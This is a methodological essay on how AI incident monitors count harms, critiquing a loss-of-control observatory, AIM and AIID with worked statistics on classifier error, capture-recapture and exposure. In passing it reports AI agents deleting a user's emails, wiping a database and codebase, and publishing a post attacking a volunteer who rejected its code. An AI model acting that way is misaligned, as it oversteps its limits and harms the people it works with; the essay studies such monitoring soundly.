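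Removing duplicates is another source of error. Software first sorted 895 posts into 809 groups based on how similar their summaries were. It then merged groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days and had at least slightly similar wording, which left 690. A review of the groups with three or more posts raised the total to 698. The authors call this review manual, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

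Without this stage the count would be badly inflated, since 112 of the 895 posts were about a single story of an agent that deleted a user's emails. But the review still had errors. Five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, were counted as five incidents. According to the authors' descriptions, two of those posts concern the same deleted database, two concern the same wiped codebase, and one is a round-up of mistakes by several agents. The database deletion had also made the news in July 2025, three months before the study period began.

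A few such cases hardly affect a total of 698. False merges could matter more, because they become more likely as incidents become more frequent. If two unrelated users lose files because of Claude in the same fortnight, the software may combine their posts into one incident. Such merges would lower the count most in the busiest months and therefore understate growth.

#### Who posts, and why it matters

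The Observatory covers only what people choose to post on X, whose users are not typical. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this but argue that the bias makes their count too low, because many people do not recognise such behaviour, do not report it or may not share their employer's transcripts. That is plausible for the number of real events, although false flags raise the count. Their argument doesn't rule out that the trend reflects a change in posting habits.

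The researchers compare the trend in incidents with two other series. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined a mention of AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents grew about three times as much as general discussion of scheming. The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for the volume of both kinds of post, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, which corresponds to about 27% a month.

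The comparison makes it unlikely that the rise merely reflects more talk about AI on X, but it does not rule out more specific changes. Developers may have started using agents much more, which could increase the number of incidents even if each agent was as obedient as before. They may also have become more willing to post a screenshot when something went wrong, perhaps because earlier posts had gone viral. Neither change would necessarily show up in the volume of general complaints. The authors list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes.

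The data are better suited to showing that a behaviour occurs at all. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected the code. The volunteer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, so outsiders could check what had happened without trusting the classifier. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on finding loss of control with public information, treats the Observatory as showing that such methods can find real cases at scale, but acknowledges that public sources alone have significant limits.

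#### The figures for July 2026

In late August 2026, the Observatory reported more than 300 incidents for July, almost twice June's total, and over 1,600 for the year so far. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described a "record pace", and AIM's entry on the story also has "record" in its title.

The earlier paper counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so unless the July total was well above 300, it was a return to the late-winter level after a quieter June. Had growth continued at 47% a month, there would have been roughly 1,900 incidents in July. The paper did not forecast this, but readers of a chart that ends in March might have expected it.

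The two sets of figures may not be comparable. The press reports give the same definition of an incident as the paper, but they do not mention whether the search terms, scoring model or duplicate removal changed after March. If the Observatory replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer model, it could rescore the February and March posts to see how much difference the change made.

### Why rare events are hard to count

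Developers who search their own usage data face a more extreme version of the problem, because the harmful conversations are a tiny fraction of the total. Take one million conversations, of which 0.15%, or 1,500, contain the harm in question. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it finds 1,350 of them and misses 150. The rest depends on its specificity:

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False flags | Total flagged | Precision |
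|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | about 2,350 | 57% |
| 99.8% | 1,350 | about 2,000 | about 3,350 | 40% |

When specificity drops by a tenth of a percentage point, the number of flagged conversations rises by more than 40%, although the conversations contain as much harm as before. An analyst who thought specificity was still 99.9% would estimate that there were about 2,600 true cases. A new version of the classifier could cause such a drop. So could a popular television series about suicide, if many users discussed the plot and the classifier mistook some of those conversations for personal distress.

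A stable classifier also distorts the trend, but it understates the change. If the true cases doubled to 3,000 and specificity stayed at 99.9%, the flagged total would grow by only 57%, because the number of false flags would not increase.

Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations overstate a classifier's precision when harmful conversations are rare in real use. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% precision on such a set wrongly flags nearly 5% of the harmless conversations. With the same error rates, its precision would be below 3% if only 0.15% of conversations were harmful.

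### Correcting the count with known error rates

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. It starts from the two ways in which an item can receive a flag. With p for the true rate, q for the share flagged, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity:

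q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the true cases that the classifier catches, and the second covers the false flags. Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with 99.9% specificity, q is 0.00235. The numerator is 0.00135 and the denominator is 0.899, so p is 0.0015, the correct rate of 0.15%. When q is 0.00335 and Sp is 0.998, the formula gives the same rate, so the corrected figures no longer show the false increase.

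In practice, nobody knows the specificity that precisely. If reviewers label 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier flagged 10 of them, the best estimate of the false-flag rate is 0.1%, but anything from about 0.05% to 0.18% is compatible with the result. Putting that range into the formula gives roughly 570 to 2,080 true cases in the million. An analyst who wrongly put specificity at 99.7% would get a negative rate.

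The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates on the test set hold for the items being counted. This is a strong assumption if the test set is a year old or comes from another platform.

### Correcting the count with an anchor sample

An anchor sample avoids that assumption. It is a random sample of the items being counted, which people label independently of the monitored system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) showed, in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, how to combine such a sample with a much larger set of automated labels and still obtain valid confidence intervals. For a simple rate, the method is:

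estimated rate = share flagged among all items + average of (human label − classifier label) in the anchor sample

Each label is 1 for a true case and 0 otherwise, so a missed case adds 1 to the sum of differences and a false flag subtracts 1.

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 20,000 of the million conversations. On average, they would find 3 misses and 20 false flags. The correction is (3 − 20) / 20,000, or −0.085%. Adding this to the flagged share of 0.235% gives a corrected share of 0.15%.

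The 95% interval is still wide, from about 0.10% to 0.20%. Using the 20,000 human labels alone would have given an only slightly wider interval. The classifier adds so little precision because it makes almost as many errors as there are true cases. At 99.8% specificity, its errors would outnumber the true cases, and this basic version of the method would be less precise than the human labels alone. Later versions give the classifier less weight when its labels are poor.

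Reviewers can get a more precise estimate with the same effort by sampling flagged and unflagged conversations separately. If they label 500 of the 2,350 flagged conversations and 19,500 of the others, the interval shrinks by about half, to roughly 1,350 to 1,800 true cases. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the classifier missed, since reviewers would find only about three of them among the 19,500. Sampling more heavily just below the classifier's cut-off would help if most missed cases are there, as long as the calculation accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

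A monitor that publishes a trend needs a new sample of human-labelled conversations in every period, because rerunning the classifier on an old labelled set will reveal changes in the model but not in what people write. The human labels need checking too. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about 20 false cases to a sample of about 20,000 conversations that contains 30 true ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation marked as harmful and a share of the others.

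### How developers have validated their own classifiers

Anthropic published one of the first detailed tests of a tool for studying AI usage. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics and checked whether the tool could recover the mix of topics. It was 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing.

That is good evidence that Clio can describe what people commonly use a chatbot for, but much weaker evidence that it can measure rare harms. Artificial conversations are usually tidier than real ones, and a system can get the shares of common topics right without the 99.9% specificity needed to count rare harms. Clio also leaves out groups with too few users to protect their privacy, so some rare harms will never appear in its results.

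Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Those reports focus on the shares of common tasks, but researchers have since studied much rarer events. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300, or about 1,150 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,150 would be false positives.

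In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly.

The same announcement said that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 responses by OpenAI's models and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians were judging whether the model had responded well, so their agreement does not show whether the classifier behind the 0.15% figure had correctly identified users at risk.

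Agreement of 71% to 77% is also not as high as it may sound, because it includes agreement by chance. If each clinician approved half of the responses, two of them would agree half the time by chance, and 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only about 0.2.

OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of the classifier behind its user estimates. To validate the 0.15% estimate, clinicians would have to review a random sample of users, both flagged and unflagged, without knowing who had been flagged. Only OpenAI can arrange that, because nobody else has the conversations.

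## Comparing the monitor with an independent record

Labelled samples show how well a classifier sorts the material it receives. Measuring how well a monitor tracks events in the world requires a reference standard, an independent record treated as closest to the truth.

Few records are suitable for checking a monitor. The record has to be independent of the monitor, because if both draw on the same newspapers, an incident that no journalist covered will be missing from both and the comparison can't reveal it. The evaluator also has to know which events should enter the record and how many of them do. Suppose a monitor lists 80 incidents, all of them real, and the record contains only half of all real incidents. About 40 of the monitor's entries will have no match, and an evaluator who counts those as false positives will put the monitor's precision at 50% when it is actually 100%. Finally,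 the record has to cover the same kind of event as the monitor, in the same places and period, so a register of crashes with injuries is a poor check on a database that includes near misses.

### Why a second monitor is a weak check

The most convenient comparison is with another monitor. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD's AIM and AIID in August 2024 for incidents that affected workers. AIM returned more than ten times as many, but the two searches differed in almost every respect:

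| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 600 | 57 |
| Scope | United States, January 2023 to August 2024 | Whole database of 721 incidents |
| Selection | Automatic "workers" tag | Keyword search, then reading by hand |
| Harms that had not yet happened | Included (35% of the total) | Excluded |

Without the future threats, AIM's figure would be about 390, still nearly seven times AIID's and from a much shorter period. Part of the remaining gap comes from the tag, which AIM also applies to people who build AI systems, whereas Ledford excluded AIID incidents about the internal management of AI companies. The AIID count also depended on the search terms. Every incident retrieved by the word "scheduling" was about labour, but searching for that word alone would have found only six of the 57.

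Two monitors of the same field can therefore report very different numbers of incidents. Ledford did not match the lists incident by incident, so it is unclear how many incidents they share, and the comparison does not show which figure is closer to the true number. Totals for whole databases also differ. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 entries for AIAAIC, another public repository, and 657 for AIID on the same day in May 2024. AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", which may explain some of the difference.

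Agreement between the two would not be much more informative, since both rely mainly on the press.

### California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas with a better record. California requires manufacturers that test them on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in AIID, which come mostly from the news. They had 75 AIID incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the two records overlap from January 2019. (The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.)

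They first compared monthly counts. AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was 0.123, so one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series relative to the other by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, when AIID lagged by two months. No shift gave a statistically significant result, so slow reporting is unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch.

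The second comparison used six phases that the researchers had adapted from epidemic surveillance: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A month with no incidents goes into the first phase. The rules sort every other month by how far its count is from the series' own average and whether the count has been rising over three months. Abraham and colleagues applied the rules to each series separately and checked how often the phases matched.

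They matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The phases matched in 13 of 85 months (15.3%). Abraham and colleagues put chance agreement at 9.7%, or about 8 months, based on how often each phase occurred in each series. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. If the months were independent, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about −0.02 to 0.15, so the result is compatible with no agreement beyond chance.

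Finally, the researchers looked for breakpoints, the dates on which the average level of a series shifts. They used the PELT algorithm, which divides a series into segments with different averages and penalizes each additional segment. It found five breakpoints in the DMV series and three in AIID's, and two of them coincided. The table also includes two dates that the researchers picked by reading the AIID reports.

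| Date | DMV collisions | AIID incidents | Researchers' reading of AIID |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| April 2020 | break | | |
| February 2021 | break | break | |
| December 2021 | break | | |
| June 2022 | | | break |
| October 2022 | | break | |
| August 2023 | break | | |
| October 2023 | | | break |
| November 2024 | break | break | |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical analysis of AIID alone cannot recover the phases in the DMV record. The figures support this conclusion for autonomous vehicles. They are weaker evidence that AIID is missing incidents it should contain, because several features of the test would have produced a mismatch between the two records even if AIID were a good monitor.

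#### Sparse counts

With fewer than one incident a month on average, chance has a large effect on AIID's monthly figures. Imagine a perfectly unbiased monitor that picks up every collision with the same small probability p. If collisions average M a month with variance V, the expected correlation between the monitor and the full record is:

√( pV / (pV + (1 − p)M) )

The paper does not report M and V, but an average of 10 collisions a month (M = 10) with a standard deviation of 5 (V = 25) would fit the range it gives. If the monitor catches 7% of collisions, the expected correlation is about 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.123, and its 95% interval, roughly −0.1 to 0.3, ends just below 0.4. Sparse counts therefore explain a good part of the weak correlation, but probably not all of it.

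Quarterly totals would be a better test. If collision numbers change slowly, the same unbiased monitor would reach a correlation of about 0.6, but there would be only about 25 quarters of data.

#### Six phases on too little data

AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules put those months in the first phase. The DMV series has no months in that phase, because California recorded at least one collision every month. The two series could therefore agree in at most 39 months (46%), and the highest possible kappa was about 0.40.

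In the 39 months when AIID had at least one incident, the phases matched 13 times, or 33%. If the DMV's phases were equally common in those months, chance agreement would be about 21% and kappa about 0.15. That is still poor, but the headline kappa of 0.062 partly reflects how often AIID had no incidents.

The phases also depend on thresholds that mean little at such low counts. A month with a single incident lies about 0.44 standard deviations above AIID's average, so it counts as "unmitigated" if the threshold is below that and "mitigated" if the threshold is 0.5. This choice moves 26 of the 128 months in the full AIID series between two phases with opposite implications for policy. The paper gives its threshold as 0.3, but its published phase shares match the results for 0.5. Two of the six phases never occur in the AIID data.

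Every breakpoint in either series falls an exact multiple of five months after January 2019, probably because the software considered only every fifth month. With only 14 possible dates, three AIID breakpoints placed at random would match at least two of the five DMV breakpoints about 27% of the time. The two matches and the three unmatched DMV breakpoints are therefore only weak evidence about whether AIID tracked the DMV record.

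#### Differences in scope

The two records also cover different things. The California DMV issues permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. The rule on *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations applies to cars operating under the two testing permits. It covers any collision that originates from the car's operation and causes property damage, injury or death, so a scraped bumper counts. If a company moves cars from testing to deployment, the number of collisions reported under this rule could fall even if the cars crash just as often.

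AIID's set of 75 is broader in that it includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge. Abraham and colleagues rated only three of the 75 as "substantial" in severity. One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerned claims that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. Neither belongs in a register of test-car collisions. The set is much narrower in its coverage of minor collisions, which rarely make the news.

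The paper's most concrete example of a missed change has the same weakness, because it compares one company's collisions with AIID's total for all companies. In the six months after Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none, while AIID's average rose slightly, by the equivalent of about two incidents over the whole period. A reader of AIID's total would not have noticed the suspension, but the fair comparison would be with AIID's entries on Cruise alone.

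A better test would match individual records. The evaluator would look in AIID for every California collision with an injury during the shared period. The share found is AIID's sensitivity for that kind of event. Monthly totals can't provide this figure, since two series could rise and fall together without sharing a single incident.

Reference records change over time too. The California State Assembly (2026) describes the DMV's rule update of 28 April 2026 as the most significant since driverless testing began in 2018. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the update expands collision reporting and requires data on miles travelled. Anyone who extends the comparison past that date should expect a jump in the DMV series unrelated to how safely the cars drive.

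### Whether expert readers did better

According to the study's abstract, expert reading of AIID "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". If that were right, a sparse database could still be useful to people who know the field.

The experts were the researchers themselves. They left out Tesla incidents, assumed companies seldom make their cars less safe, and looked for reports that marked a change in how many cars were on the road. They chose three dates. In February 2016, a Google car collided with a bus. In June 2022, a Cruise car was in a crash that injured several people in San Francisco, which they took as a sign that Cruise was expanding. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the company later left the market.

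The first date lies outside the shared period, so the DMV comparison cannot confirm it. October 2023 is two months after a DMV break, which is a good match if the software could only place breaks every five months. June 2022 is six months after the nearest DMV break. A six-month margin is generous, because about three-quarters of the months in the shared period lie within six months of one of the five breaks. Two months picked at random would both fall within that margin more than half the time.

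The readers also knew the history, since anyone who follows self-driving cars knows that Cruise stopped operating in October 2023. The paper does not describe any step to keep them from seeing the DMV results before they chose their dates. They may have identified the boundary from memory rather than from AIID. Using experts is still reasonable, because their prior knowledge is part of their value, but the study cannot show how much AIID added.

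A convincing test would have several readers from outside the team commit to their dates before seeing the DMV data. The evaluator would set the permitted margin of error in advance and count false boundaries as well as correct ones. A second group could list dates without access to AIID, and if it did as well as the first, the database would have contributed nothing to the readers' accuracy.

### A stable result without a reference standard

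Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes, for which no official register exists. They analysed 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools and for Google searches for "deepfake", then ran the breakpoint algorithm on what remained. The algorithm identified a lasting shift in March 2022. The adjusted counts averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean for the next 43 months, and the researchers describe the change as irreversible.

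They then varied the settings and found in each case that a low period gave way to a high one. They present this as evidence that the signal is robust enough to inform decisions. But the start of the high period moved:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the high period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Popularity of tools fades faster (half-life of 6 or 12 months) | February 2022 |
| Half-life of 24 months, as in the main analysis | September 2021 |
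| Lower penalty, which allows more segments | January 2023 |

The last version also casts doubt on whether the change is irreversible. In that version, the high period ends in January 2025, and the adjusted level is then close to the average again. The raw count was highest in those final months, at 13.2 incidents a month, but the popularity of the tools had grown even faster. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether the risk returned to normal or the measure of popularity merely grew faster than the risk.

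One of the stability checks could hardly have failed. The researchers found that the result held for any threshold between −0.05 and +0.43. The lower number is the average level of the higher of the two early segments, and the upper number is the average level of the late segment, so any threshold between them must separate the early segments from the late one. The threshold they had used for cars, −0.3, lies outside that range and would have classified 81% of all months as endemic, and they rejected it as implausible.

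The proposed cause does not fit well either. The paper links the break to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping tools, but its own list of tools dates Roop's "viral explosion" to 2023.

A more basic limitation is that every version uses the same AIID entries. If journalists and volunteers became more interested in deepfakes in 2022 and 2023 for reasons that Google searches do not capture, each version would show a rise whether or not deepfakes had become more common. Changing the settings shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but it can't reveal an error in the data that all the versions share.

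These findings can reach the public quickly. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post in 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud a "default business model". Four days later, they report, a Guardian headline cited a "study" as saying that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. An evaluator checking such a claim needs a source that does not depend on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from platforms for harms as common as sexual deepfakes.

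### Estimating what every list missed

Where no register exists, comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

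Epidemiologists use lists of cases in the same way. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that estimated tuberculosis cases in Portugal and the number of patients missing from a cancer registry. The usual formula is Chapman's estimator, a small correction of the simple proportion. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of incidents on both, the estimated total is:

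N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In an invented example, one database lists 120 AI incidents, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The estimated total is 121 × 201 / 61 − 1, or about 398 incidents, with a 95% interval of roughly 340 to 456. Together the databases contain 260 different incidents, so about 138 would be missing from both. The first database would have a sensitivity of about 30% and the second about 50%.

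The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Two lists drawn from the same news coverage violate that assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but newspapers covered only 400. The first database includes 30% of the covered incidents (120) and the second includes 50% (200). If the two selections are independent, 60 incidents will appear in both. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is again 398, which is very close to the 400 incidents covered but far below the 1,000 that occurred.

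Even if every incident could reach either list, those that receive more attention are more likely to reach both, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' financial filings, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A failure at a small company in Vietnam is likely to be missing from both AIM and AIID, so a capture–recapture estimate from those two is best read as a minimum.

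Other errors raise the estimate. If the evaluator fails to recognise 10 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 398 to about 476. False entries also raise it, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. If 40 of the 200 entries in the second database are not real incidents, removing them lowers the estimate from 398 to about 318. Both databases therefore need to use the same definition of an incident, and a person should check the matches.

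The best remedy for lists that draw on the same news coverage is to pair a news database with a list built from other records, such as court filings, insurance claims or complaints to a regulator. A third list also lets the evaluator test whether two of them overlap more than expected. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses records of which reporting systems captured each known fatal incident to estimate how many incidents no system reported. But extra lists can't correct for incidents that have no chance of appearing on any of them.

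### Planting test incidents

An evaluator can also find misses by writing or adapting realistic incident reports, such as news articles or posts, and adding them to the monitor's input without telling the people who run it day to day. If the monitor flags 160 of 200 planted incidents, its sensitivity to them is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%.

Planting works well for rare events, because the evaluator does not have to search millions of items for a few true ones. It also shows at which stage a monitor misses incidents. In the Loss of Control Observatory's process, for example, a planted post could fail the keyword search, the first screen or the final scoring, and each failure would need a different fix. Planted items can also test whether a monitor removes duplicates. Three articles about one invented event, spread over ten days, would show whether AIM creates one entry or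 several.

Invented incidents tend to be clearer than real ones, and they contain only the kinds of harm that the evaluator thought of. If a language model writes them, a monitor built on a similar model may detect them unusually easily. Real cases from other languages or from companies' private records, with the names and details changed, make a harder test. The evaluator should also include decoys, such as a film review about a dangerous robot, to check whether the monitor wrongly flags them.

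The planted items should go into the monitor's private input or a copy of it, never onto the public internet, where other people could mistake them for news. Someone also has to keep a list of them and remove them all before the monitor publishes its figures.

Planted articles also test only what happens after a journalist has written a story.

### Auditing what the monitor discarded

A random sample of unflagged material, labelled by people as in an anchor sample, avoids the problem of realism because the items are real. Its usefulness depends on how much material the monitor discards. If reviewers check n random items and find no missed incidents, the true rate of misses could still be as high as about 3/n (the rule of three). For 3,000 items, that upper limit is 0.1%.

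An upper limit of 0.1% on the share of discarded events that are true incidents would be useful for AIM. AIM discards about 355,000 events a year, so it would miss at most about 355 incidents a year. It keeps at least 3,650 events a year. If those were all true incidents, its sensitivity to the events it receives would be at least 91%.

The same audit would be of little use for the Loss of Control Observatory, because if even 0.1% of the 3.2 million posts discarded by its first screen described real incidents, there would be more than four times as many of those posts as incidents it found. Planting test posts would work better.

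Auditors should read the original articles or posts, not the summaries given to the classifier. For AIM, they should also sample news that has no AI-related tag, because the classifier never receives it.

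## Separating more harm from more use and more reporting

Because an incident count is the product of exposure (the amount of use in which a harm could occur), harm per use and the share of harms reported, several changes can produce the same rise. Take an invented chatbot. In the first year people hold 10 million conversations with it, 20 in every million do harm, and 5% of those harms reach the monitor, which records 10 incidents. In the second year it records 20. Three quite different stories fit:

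| | Conversations | Harms per million | Share reported | Actual harms | Reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Second year, if use doubled | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Second year, if the chatbot became more dangerous | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Second year, if reporting doubled | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 |

Counts this small can also differ by chance. If the expected number were 15 in both years, a split at least as uneven as 10 and 20 would occur about one time in ten.

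Published arguments often cite rising incident counts without adjusting for growth in use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, cites the Stanford AI Index's counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 under a heading about the "acceleration" of documented harm. It takes the increase as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. But the count grew at a steady rate, by 56% and then 55%, and use grew too. Average weekly ChatGPT users rose about 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. The AI Index covers all kinds of AI, so ChatGPT use is not the right denominator for its counts, but without some measure of use, they can't show whether AI became more harmful per use.

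### Estimating the three factors

The unit of exposure should match how the harm arises, such as miles for crashes or conversations for bad advice. Good exposure data are rare outside road traffic, so analysts use proxies. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars, bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site give to software, and gave less weight to older ones. Stars track use imperfectly, because people can star a tool without running it or make deepfakes in an app without visiting GitHub.

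Analysts can estimate harm per use by having people label a random sample of real conversations, or by running controlled tests. Often they instead divide estimated harm by estimated exposure, so any error in the exposure estimate carries over to the rate.

The probability that a harm is reported is the hardest factor to estimate because it requires a record of unreported harms, which victim surveys can supply. Mengesha and colleagues cite US survey research from 2005–2017 in which about 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so there were about 20 victims for each one who complained. Where no survey exists, analysts may adjust for public attention, as Abraham and colleagues did with Google searches. This adjustment can remove part of a real increase in harm, since an increase in deepfakes would also make more people search for the word.

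An analyst can estimate the percentage change in harm without knowing what share of incidents gets reported, as long as that share stays constant. If it rose from 5% to 8%, a flat level of harm would look like a 60% increase.

There are good reasons to doubt that a stable share of AI harms gets reported. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty among the features that help an incident get into a news-based database. The fiftieth lawsuit linking a chatbot to a suicide may get less national coverage than the first, so the count could level off while the harm keeps growing. The count also depends on the mix of harms. Suppose the press covers half of all deaths and 1% of minor injuries. If deaths rise from 10 to 20 while minor injuries fall from 1,000 to 500, there are 15 reports in both years, even though deaths have doubled and total harms have almost halved.

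### Evidence tiers and trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues' framework compares two periods. The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for each, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source, such as crash filings, covers the question |
| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together allow an estimate |
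| 3 | Expert elicitation | No data support even a rough estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstention | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the result. The directions of the two trends then give a trajectory:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
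| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't determine either trend, the question is labeled "Unclassifiable." The labels don't measure the scale of harm, so a harm can be labeled "Mitigating" even when its total is large and growing, as long as use grows faster.

Self-driving cars are a favourable case for the method. US federal crash reports, a Tier 1 source, rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, and the framework gives Mitigating a weight of 91%. The 2025 mileage is the least certain of these figures. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's published milestones by its share of the industry, using the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). If companies differ in safety, a company's share of crashes is a poor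 guide to its share of miles. Using the less favourable 68% alone still gives about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million, a fall of about a fifth from 2024.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main case has much weaker data. The question, in the SORT format, is how many conversations there are in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No Tier 1 source exists, so they combine proxies in three steps to estimate the number.

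1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. In any week, 0.15% of them have a relevant conversation. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Added up over the weeks, exposure is about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
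3. The chatbot responds badly in 60% of them until July 2025, in 20% in August and September, and in 8% from October. The changes follow new versions of ChatGPT's default model. Harmful conversations then number about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure grew threefold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 times its former level. The paper inverts the division as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right. Rising exposure and falling harm per use make the trajectory Mitigating.

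To show how certain the result is, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, u. The framework treats the true value as log-normal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a 95% interval from the estimate divided by u to the estimate multiplied by u. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so the 95% interval for harm in 2025 is 2 million to 8 million. These factors are judgements, and the paper gives no formula for setting them. A computer then repeatedly draws values for all four quantities and classifies each draw, treating any trend smaller than about 5% as flat.

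The published result is Mitigating 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. These figures are adjusted from the model's draws. Rerunning the model with the same inputs puts about 82% of draws in Mitigating, 14% in Escalating and 4% in neither. The framework then caps the combined share of Mitigating and Escalating at the difference between them, here about 68%, and moves the rest to Unclassifiable. The adjustment is a reasonable way to discourage overconfidence. But Mitigating is still six times as likely as Escalating under the model, so reading 58.6% as "slightly better than even" understates the finding.

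### How much depends on the assumptions

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure cancels most of the inputs. The result, harm per conversation, is the average share of bad responses, which was 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The number of users, the American share and the 0.15% affect exposure but barely affect harm per conversation.

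#### The 0.15% figure

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to every week since January 2024. Even if the rate was different in earlier weeks, exposure would still have risen unless such conversations were more than three times as common per user in 2024 as in 2025, and nothing published suggests they were.

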